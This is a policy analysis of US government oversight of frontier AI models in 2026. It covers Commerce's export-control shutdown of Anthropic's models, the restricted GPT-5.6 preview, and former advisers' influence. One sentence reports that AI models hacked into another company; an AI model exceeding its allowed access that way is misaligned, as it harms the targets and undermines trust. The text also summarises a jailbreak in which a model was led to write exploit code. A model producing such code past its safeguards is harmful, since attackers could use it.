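Before the order, CAISI, the Commerce Department center, handled most federal testing of frontier models. The order does not mention it by name. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators examine models before and after public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, the agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, and the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations.

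But CAISI is small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that even a bill to strengthen it would raise its funding to only $20 million, and that no statute sets out its current duties. The center therefore has little protection against officials who want to redirect it, as several did in the following months.

In June administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo relayed in *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August Khanna (2026), in a *Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, asked for the reasons. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, cited press reports that the White House had ousted two of the center's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Fall, and that CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements. (Earlier coverage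 had described Fall's departure as a resignation.)

On October 12, The Information reported that three senior officials of the center, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official cited coordination problems. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized the report, added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would be April, the month of Mythos Preview.

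The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). According to ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI belongs to a cabinet department that takes orders from the president, so it was never independent in the way a court is. But its staff could reach a technical finding before anyone decided what to do about it. If they answer to the same offices that negotiate with companies over releases, outsiders can't easily tell whether a finding led to a decision or the other way round. Findings could be biased toward clearing a friendly company's model or toward faulting an unfriendly one's. Publication would be the obvious check, but the center no longer publishes,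 so the public learned what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic.

### The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release (Reuters, published by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

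On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without an individual license from Commerce, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

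Officials gave at least three reasons for suspending access to the models. In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through others. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics, and that the company understood the real concern to be a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, and that Anthropic had already turned down a request to pause the release.

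Each reason implies a different way to end the controls: screening foreign customers, improving safeguards, or waiting. Anthropic eventually improved the safeguards, which suggests that the jailbreak mattered most. But the controls ended within the few weeks that the official had predicted, so the passage of time may also have contributed.

Researchers at Amazon reported the jailbreak. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, attackers could get the same help from models already on sale while Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest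 in that conclusion, and the government published no analysis of its own. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, also asked for the restrictions to end.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce's export-control bureau confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular product. The bureau had sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Using one to restrict access to an AI model was new. For legal authority, Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence end uses and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

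*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, found that the regulation fit the letter poorly, because the regulation concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries and the letter covered every foreign national. The word "export" is a deeper problem. Under Commerce's rules, giving technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country only if the technology is "released" to them. A Fable 5 user types a prompt and reads the answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

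Commerce's best reply is that access to a model gradually releases its technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory puts an enormous number of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, even though an engineer can work backward from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one. Commerce might have had a firmer basis if it had put model weights on its list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created that category, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025.

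Four House members, two from each party, raised similar doubts with Lutnick in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked twelve questions, including whether Commerce had held the consultation and given the public notice that the statute requires before naming an emerging technology, whether other available models had the same capability, and who in the administration decided if access could resume. They asked for answers by June 26.

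On June 26 Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for approved organizations listed in an annex to a second letter. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain that phrase, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

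By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the purpose of the 18 days is unclear.

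Anthropic announced at the same time that it would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a common voluntary standard for the industry. It described these commitments as a mix of existing practice and new proposals, so outsiders can't tell how much it conceded to get its models back.

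### The limited release of GPT-5.6

During the same weeks, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. No agency issued an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

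OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to a group that Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put at around 20 companies. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said that it had told the government who the partners were, which makes it sound as if the company chose them. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN report on KEYT.

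No one has cited a legal basis for the request, and officials didn't need one to ask for something the company was free to refuse. They made the request for security reasons. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's published tests only partly support this. On one benchmark of exploiting software flaws, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack without assembling a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework.

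The restriction lasted 13 days. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the general release followed on July 9. Neither side published any conditions. OpenAI had said at the start that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It said it was complying with the request because that was the quickest way to a broad release.

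### How far the system meets the definition of licensing

Full licensing has four elements: a company needs permission before it acts, the authority decides by criteria that applicants can find out, the authority penalizes companies that act without permission, and applicants can appeal a refusal. FDA drug approval has all four. A system with only the permission requirement and penalties is still licensing, but it leaves applicants dependent on officials' goodwill.

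| Element | June 2026 order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None needed | A license for any access by foreign nationals, imposed three days after release | None needed by law, though officials approved customers during the preview |
| Criteria | A classified threshold for cyber capability | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no published test | Security concerns, with no published test |
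| Sanction | None | Civil and criminal penalties | None stated |
| Appeal | None | Within Commerce, with limited review by courts; Anthropic negotiated | None; OpenAI negotiated |

The two cases differ most on permission. Lutnick imposed a legal requirement on Anthropic, whereas OpenAI agreed to a request. But that request came within two weeks of OpenAI's main competitor losing two products, and OpenAI could reasonably suspect that it would receive a similar letter if it didn't limit its release.

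Criteria are the weakest element. The NSA's threshold would at least be a criterion, even if a secret one, but in June it did not exist yet. Lutnick acted ten days into the 60 that the order allowed for building the benchmark, and the order had given his department only a consulting role.

An appeal would have been hard to win in time. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most ordinary judicial review of agency action, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the models and their outputs are informational materials, which another export statute protects. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

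In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to license films only if the censor decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and had to defend a refusal promptly in court. The June 2026 arrangement would fail all three constitutional requirements if courts came to treat a model's outputs as protected speech.

### A developer that declines review

Suppose an American developer finishes a model that is better at hacking than Mythos 5. The developer suspects that the model exceeds the NSA's threshold, but declines the review and releases the model to paying customers.

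Under the June 2026 order, a company that declines to submit a model for review breaks no rule, and the NSA has no power to demand the model. Once the model is released, government testers can buy access like anyone else, and they may find something alarming within days. The Office of the National Cyber Director might then ask for a pause, which the company is also free to refuse.

An "is informed" letter could arrive by the end of the week. A developer that can't tell which of its users are American then has to shut the model down for everyone or risk prosecution. The need for a full shutdown comes more from this practical weakness than from the law. If the developer had verified its customers' citizenship, it could keep serving Americans, though its own foreign employees would lose access, and the letter would work as an export control rather than a recall. Developers worried about a repeat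 of June 12 therefore have a reason to start verifying citizenship.

The developer could sue, and according to the Harvard essay it would have a good case. But it would lose revenue and customers while the case was pending, and federal agencies might become less willing to buy from it. Most companies would therefore negotiate, as Anthropic did.

If the developer had instead published the model's weights for anyone to download, a letter on Friday would be nearly useless, because copies would be on servers around the world. The letter might also be unlawful, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. The government therefore has the least leverage over releases that are hardest to undo, unless it has advance notice, and this developer has declined the one procedure meant to provide that notice.

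Anthropic gave the government access before launch and lost its models anyway, so joining the review does not guarantee that a developer will keep its models. It does give the developer early warning of what worries officials, and probably some goodwill. Until the government offers a guarantee, the main reason to join is fear of what happens to those who stay out.

### The White House's denial

In July a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies, that all testing and meetings are voluntary, and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The same CNBC report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), quoted sources who largely contradicted the official. One said that "Gold Eagle", the administration's newly launched clearinghouse for finding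 and fixing software flaws, would put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models early. Another said that developers would need explicit government approval for their partners.

The denial accurately describes the June 2026 order but not what happened that month, since Anthropic had no say in when Fable 5 came back. OpenAI's case is more open to interpretation. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, as Fortune (2026) noted. Quartz (2026) described the outcome as a "state-curated access list", which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that companies alone decide the scope of releases.

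Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for calling the system licensing. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to a license. He argues that the export controls on Anthropic are a standing threat that makes every later request close to an instruction, and that the "green light" for GPT-5.6 then made government approval a normal part of a launch. Because outsiders can't see the rules, a president could favor one company over another, perhaps one in which he or his family has invested. Conner also imagines the Republican National Committee receiving a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" while its Democratic counterpart does not.

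Conner works for a liberal think tank and has no evidence that anything like this has happened. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that nobody can check whether it was legitimate. Transformer, an AI policy publication, was similarly critical, although it thinks some form of licensing may be necessary. It objected that this version was arbitrary, came after the release, and followed no agreed threshold. Transformer also could not tell whether safety or dislike of Anthropic motivated the action, because the administration was already in a dispute with the company over military uses of its models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that dislike was not the whole explanation, since officials had no comparable dispute with OpenAI but restricted its model too.

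The best defense of the White House is that June was an interim period, in which officials improvised because the framework did not exist and two very capable models arrived within three weeks of each other. OpenAI described its restraint as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process. On July 21 Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, which looks like the cooperation the order describes. But "is informed" letters and the framework are both confidential. If another developer had quietly delayed a model, outsiders could not tell whether it had used its own judgment or received a letter from Commerce.

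"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and plausibly describes what happened to OpenAI. Whether it describes the system since August depends on a document the public can't read.

### The security case for early access

There is still a case for giving the government early access to models. When a developer releases a model that can find and exploit software flaws, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Attackers need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write patches and get thousands of organizations to install them. Giving defenders a few weeks' head start reduces the attackers' advantage. This is the reasoning behind Glasswing, and the order extends it to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which a developer might overlook or not consider worth its time. Government agencies also have information about foreign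 hackers that they can't share with a company.

The concern became harder to dismiss in July. According to Forlini, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three such incidents involving its own models.

The argument supports early access much better than it supports what Lutnick did on June 12. His letter took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had selected, some of them for two weeks or more. An article in Lawfare accepted that export controls on a model of this class could be justified, given what a hostile actor might do to financial systems and infrastructure if the model's guardrails failed. But it treated the controls on advanced chips as a warning, because after three years of them the gap with China had narrowed. Chinese models with downloadable weights had also risen from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter,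 a large service that gives access to many models, to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. One platform's traffic is a poor measure of capability, since people also choose these models because they are cheap.

Stronger evidence came on July 17, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model that largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded that America would lose the AI race if it bogged itself down in rules that the rest of the world ignores. Foreign competition does limit what a review can achieve, because holding back an American model gains only a few weeks if a comparable foreign one is only weeks behind. Those weeks can still be useful if defenders use them to fix software, which is a reason to keep the review short and give defenders access to the model from the start.

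Even on the evening it lost its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to losing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release anything, because no safeguard yet withstands every attempt to get around it.

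### Why some executives came to prefer Biden-era rules

By the end of June, the changes had left some people in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Much of the industry had strongly supported Trump because he promised to leave it alone.

The attraction for a company planning a launch is predictability. The paperwork under Biden's order was a nuisance, but a company could work out before training whether it would owe the government reports, and could then release the model when it liked. In June 2026, by contrast, the threshold was secret and unfinished, and a company could learn three days after launch that it had a problem, with no one able to say how long it would last.

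Executives who spoke on the record mostly asked for predictability. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga and an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought government involvement was important and wanted a better balance between safety and broad access. Neither called for Biden's order to return, and there is little evidence that anyone in the industry wants the order itself back.

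Even if they did, that would not settle the matter, because Biden's order would have left officials in the same position as on June 12, with a worrying report and export law as the most readily available tool.

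## Former advisers and how they influence policy

Much of what happened in June 2026 depended on letters, requests and phone calls between a few officials and a few companies. People who have left office can still affect decisions made this way, because they know the officials and often still talk to them. Two former advisers have drawn most of the attention. David Sacks, the first AI czar, left the post in March 2026 and two months later helped stop Trump from signing an order. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the AI Action Plan, became a critic of the administration and then an OpenAI executive.

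### Four routes of influence

An adviser influenced a policy if the policy would have been different without him. This is hard to show, because presidents choose advisers who already agree with them. When a policy matches an adviser's views, the president may have wanted it anyway.

| Route | Evidence that would show it | What a counterfactual test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a text in office | Dated drafts showing which passages the adviser wrote and his superiors kept | A good idea of what another drafter would have written under the same instructions |
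| Personal access to the president | Call records, accounts from both sides, and a decision that changes soon afterward | The president's intentions just before the conversation, and who else was lobbying him |
| Public argument after leaving | Officials who cite the proposal or copy its wording | Proof that they did not already have the idea from someone else |
| Employment by a regulated company | Meeting records, and a change in the company's position or treatment after the hire | The company's position and access before the hire |

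Little of this evidence is public. Journalists rely mostly on anonymous officials, who may want to claim credit or shift blame.

### David Sacks in office and afterward

Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast on technology and politics. Trump picked him in December 2024. Fortune (2024) explained that he would be a special government employee, which meant he could work at most 130 days a year and did not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets. The cap counts days worked, according to a wire story carried by WDEZ, so a part-time adviser can keep the post for much longer than 130 days. Conflict-of-interest rules still applied to him, but in 2025 the White House granted him waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping some investments.

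*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks helped build Trump's first AI agenda on the idea that China, not catastrophic risk, was the main threat, and that the government should clear away regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that the agenda had begun to take shape on the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires, and *All-In* co-hosted the event at which Trump unveiled the action plan. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted that Sacks also wanted looser controls on chip exports to China. But he didn't always push for the most aggressive option. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI* reported that he and Trump quietly scaled back the order on state AI laws.

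David Sacks stepped down as AI and crypto czar in late March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council makes recommendations and has no authority over agencies. The White House named its first members on March 25 in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). According to Basu, the members include the investor Marc Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Friedberg, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks.

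The label "former adviser" only partly fits Sacks. In September Basu described him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. He has also endorsed a campaign operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favor tougher rules.

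### The cancelled signing of May 21, 2026

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on frontier models the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, a Politico story by Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), gives the most detailed account of the hours in between. Sacks had helped review the order that week, and White House officials thought he was generally happy with it. On Wednesday night he began to voice concern that the voluntary review might one day become mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling anyone, including his own staff. He argued that companies were already cooperating,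 and that reviews before release would slow them down and help China. A senior White House official said that Sacks "derailed" the order.

That is about as direct as testimony on presidential decisions gets, and the timing fits. But there were at least four other possible causes:

- **Trump's own views.** A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation".
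- **Other callers.** Elon Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied having killed the order, as The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reported. Semafor added that the opponents had sympathizers at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.
- **Industry complaints.** Industry officials had already been pushing for a much shorter review period.
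- **The guest list.** Several chief executives couldn't come at such short notice. Four people told Politico that this was part of the reason for the delay.

If any one of these was enough, the order would have failed that day even if Sacks hadn't called. The official who blamed him also had a motive, since it is safer to blame an outsider than the president. But Trump had agreed to a public ceremony, which suggests that on Wednesday he still meant to sign. Someone probably changed his mind overnight, and Sacks is the best-documented candidate. It is unclear how much he added to what Musk and Zuckerberg said.

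The way the White House wrote the order made it easier to stop. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating the wording. But the text never went through the formal interagency process, according to a source cited in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays a second Politico story. The National Cyber Director's lawyers had also asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing it. Formal review would have given everyone a deadline for objecting. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the lack of such a process is the real problem, because policy then depends on whoever spoke to the president last.

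### Whether Sacks won

Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days later. Sacks had arguably won. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had obtained a 30-day review period, kept the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause disclaiming any mandatory license. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded from the order's text that opponents of regulation were still in charge, though it saw the 30 days as a compromise.

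Others saw the signing as a defeat for Sacks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* called it a victory for Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, who had revived the proposal with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Trump approved the text on the night of June 1 after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Ball, who disliked the order for his own reasons, called it "a significant loss" for Sacks's side.

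The May draft was already voluntary, covered only models above a capability threshold, and ruled out licensing, so Sacks can't have won those terms with his call on May 21. He may have won them earlier, while officials were still drafting, but the Axios source doesn't give dates.

Little changed after the call except the length of the review, so the call can account for a twelve-day delay and, at most, a review period 60 days shorter. Industry officials had also been requesting the shorter period on their own. Sacks mostly lost, since he had argued against any government review of frontier models before release and Trump signed anyway.

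According to Kahn, Sacks had told Trump that voluntary vetting would turn into de facto licensing. De facto licensing came instead through export law, which Lutnick used ten days after the signing to force Anthropic's models offline. By late June, Axios reported, Sacks was warning in public that limits on access to the best American models would undercut Trump's own strategy. He would have had less need to go public if he could have settled the question with a phone call. The controls ended within days of his warning, but Anthropic's new safeguards and its negotiations with Commerce explain that at least as well.

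### Officials who pull in other directions

Sacks did not get more from his access, partly because officials who ran departments disagreed with him. Politico's sources described three camps, according to TechCentral.ie. Sacks argued for light regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, mainly to keep them from China. Wiles and Bessent were in the middle and favored a voluntary first look for the government.

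Officials did not split into clear camps over AI oversight. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly suggested a licensing system like the one for drugs, while his deputy, Baasch, was working with Sacks to rule one out. Wiles, supposedly a moderate supporter of oversight, rebuked Hassett on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

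Bessent had the strongest institutional position. In April he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large financial firms to an urgent meeting about Mythos, as CSIS recounts. He also needed an order because he wanted to explore a similar framework with China, and according to WIRED those talks were on hold until the administration had settled its domestic policy.

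Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gets less press coverage than Sacks but has gained more formal responsibility, most recently over senior staff from the federal testing center. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence as passing from Sacks and the departing Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped the original agenda together, to a broader group that included Lutnick.

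Jay Clayton's appointment in October helps show how far the *All-In* circle's influence went. In mid-September, Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" in a phone call to the podcast's conference. Chamath Palihapitiya, another of its hosts, was reportedly under discussion for the new top AI job, according to Basu. Trump instead chose Clayton, a lawyer who had run the Securities and Exchange Commission in his first term, to chair the Super Intelligence Force. The task force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would consult consumers and religious organizations as well as AI companies (Fortune), which would include some of the people most suspicious of the industry.

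In *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, Schwartz blames staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views for upending the administration's plans. Turnover probably helps outsiders like Sacks, who has known the president through the changes in staff. But it also means that new officials may not honor concessions he won from their predecessors.

### Dean Ball: from the action plan to OpenAI

Ball has used three of the four routes, and there is no sign that he has had the fourth, regular access to the president. He moved from the think-tank world into government as a senior policy adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *Biography*, Ball describes himself as the "primary staff drafter" of the AI Action Plan, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) credits him with "co-authorship", and news stories call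 him the plan's architect.

Few people dispute that Ball wrote much of the plan, but it's less clear how much of the content was his. Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the introduction, and a staff drafter works to instructions. The plan kept model evaluations and research on controlling AI systems, and Ball has since advised METR, which evaluates frontier models, and an institute devoted to verifying AI systems. This is consistent with Ball having protected those passages, but also with his superiors having wanted them all along. Outsiders can't tell which without the earlier drafts.

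Ball left soon after the plan came out and became a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank. He also wrote a newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, where he could speak freely about his former employer. When Trump signed the June 2026 order, Ball called it a mistake that prepared the way for licensing, and thought it "egregious" to classify the details of a supposedly voluntary system. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, he had also criticized the situation before the order, describing the government's informal access to models through back channels as "opaque and essentially lawless".

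The June order shows how hard it is to trace the influence of public argument on policy. Ball and Kevin Frazier had called in Lawfare for a "kick the tires" period, in which the government could try out a model before its release. The order's review is similar, as Frazier himself points out. But the Commerce Department already had testing agreements with developers, and officials could have arrived at the review by extending those. If they did take the idea from Ball, they turned it into something he opposed.

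On July 6, 2026, Ball became head of Strategic Futures, a new team at OpenAI, reporting to chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between AI companies, governments and society, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). Dina saw the hire as part of OpenAI's preparations for selling shares to the public. Ball told Axios that a frontier lab is a new kind of institution and that he wanted to help shape it (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

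According to his newsletter, quoted in a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors ties between government and business, the team will work both on legislative proposals and on governance inside the company. He could therefore bring OpenAI's interests to Washington, or some of his own ideas about oversight into OpenAI. He also remains a non-resident fellow at the think tank, so readers of anything he publishes there need to know who pays his salary.

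Less than two weeks after Dean Ball started at OpenAI, a top Pentagon official and a key adviser to the administration attacked his views on regulation. The attacks might complicate the company's dealings with the government, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). His record as a critic had made him credible outside the administration, but it was now a liability for his employer.

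OpenAI also had plenty of access to the White House before it hired Ball, and any claim about what he has added has to account for that access. In May, Semafor reported that the White House had given the company approval to pursue regulation at the state level, even though the administration was threatening states over AI laws it disliked. So far no published account has linked Ball to a change in OpenAI's policies or in how the administration treats the company.

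### Former officials at other developers

Other frontier developers have recruited former officials from administrations of both parties. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone on its board in June 2024, a few months after he retired as head of the NSA, a post he had held under Trump and Biden. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of Biden's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council. In February 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in the same administration, its president and vice chairman in January 2026.

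Lobbying firms hire from the same pool. The author of BGR's analysis of the June order, for instance, is a former counsel to Vance.

Companies seem to make these appointments to protect themselves from the government, but it isn't clear that they work. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the same month that Liddell joined its board, and Commerce forced its models offline four months later. The wrong hire can also provoke the government. After Microsoft recruited Lisa Monaco, Biden's deputy attorney general, Trump publicly demanded in September 2025 that the company fire her. Nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared without Liddell. Companies in trouble with an administration have the most reason to hire people it likes, so simply comparing companies that made such hires with those that didn't would make the hires look less useful than they are.

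### The revolving-door argument

Critics see a conflict of interest in all this movement between government and industry. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) charges that Sacks, a venture capitalist with extensive AI and crypto investments, has steered policy to the industry's benefit. The general argument has three premises:

1. Officials who own part of an industry, or hope to work in it later, have a reason to favor it while in office.
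2. Companies hire former officials partly for their contacts and their knowledge of how the government thinks.
3. Former officials get a hearing that other people don't.

From these the critics conclude that policy ends up closer to what the companies want than it otherwise would.

The first premise clearly applies to Sacks, who had investments in the industry he advised on. That doesn't show that the investments changed his advice. His policies matched what he and his friends had long been saying on podcasts, and people often invest in things they sincerely believe in. But conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can't see motives, so his sincerity does little to resolve the concern. The premise applies less well to Ball, who took a job at OpenAI nearly a year after the action plan and spent much of that year criticizing policies that OpenAI supported, including the June order.

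The second premise is plausible but hard to test, because former advisers have both expertise and contacts. Kwon's praise of Ball for having thought seriously about risk and governance is accurate, but any company would say the same.

The events of May 21 are the best evidence for the third premise. Hardly anyone else could have called the president that morning and had him listen. But Zuckerberg also got through to Trump, and he had never worked for the government apart from his seat on the science council. The callers all had wealth and a relationship with the president. Stricter rules for former officials would not have stopped most of those calls.

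Another problem with the conclusion is that the companies do not all want the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the review that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg opposed. If Sacks shifted policy toward industry that morning, he shifted it toward what some companies wanted, over the position of two of the leading developers. Critics could fairly answer that this is no better, since a regulator that favors particular firms harms competition more than one that is lenient with all of them.

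The usual defense of letting people move between government and industry is that government needs people who understand the technology, and most of them work in the industry. This argument is strong in the case of the federal testing center, because few people can judge whether a model's safeguards work unless they have helped build some. Frontier developers also pay far more than the government does, so a rule that kept evaluators out of the industry for years afterward would deter many from joining the government. Collin Burns, whom the White House reportedly ousted from the center's leadership, had done safety research at OpenAI.

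It is a much weaker defense of Sacks, because advising a president on AI policy takes some knowledge of the industry but does not require keeping a financial stake in it. White House spokesman Kush Desai offered a different defense, telling Basu that Trump's open line to technology leaders is a major reason America's lead has widened. If that is right, the president has a reason to listen to them, but it does not explain why one of them should be able to reopen a finished text on the morning of the signing.

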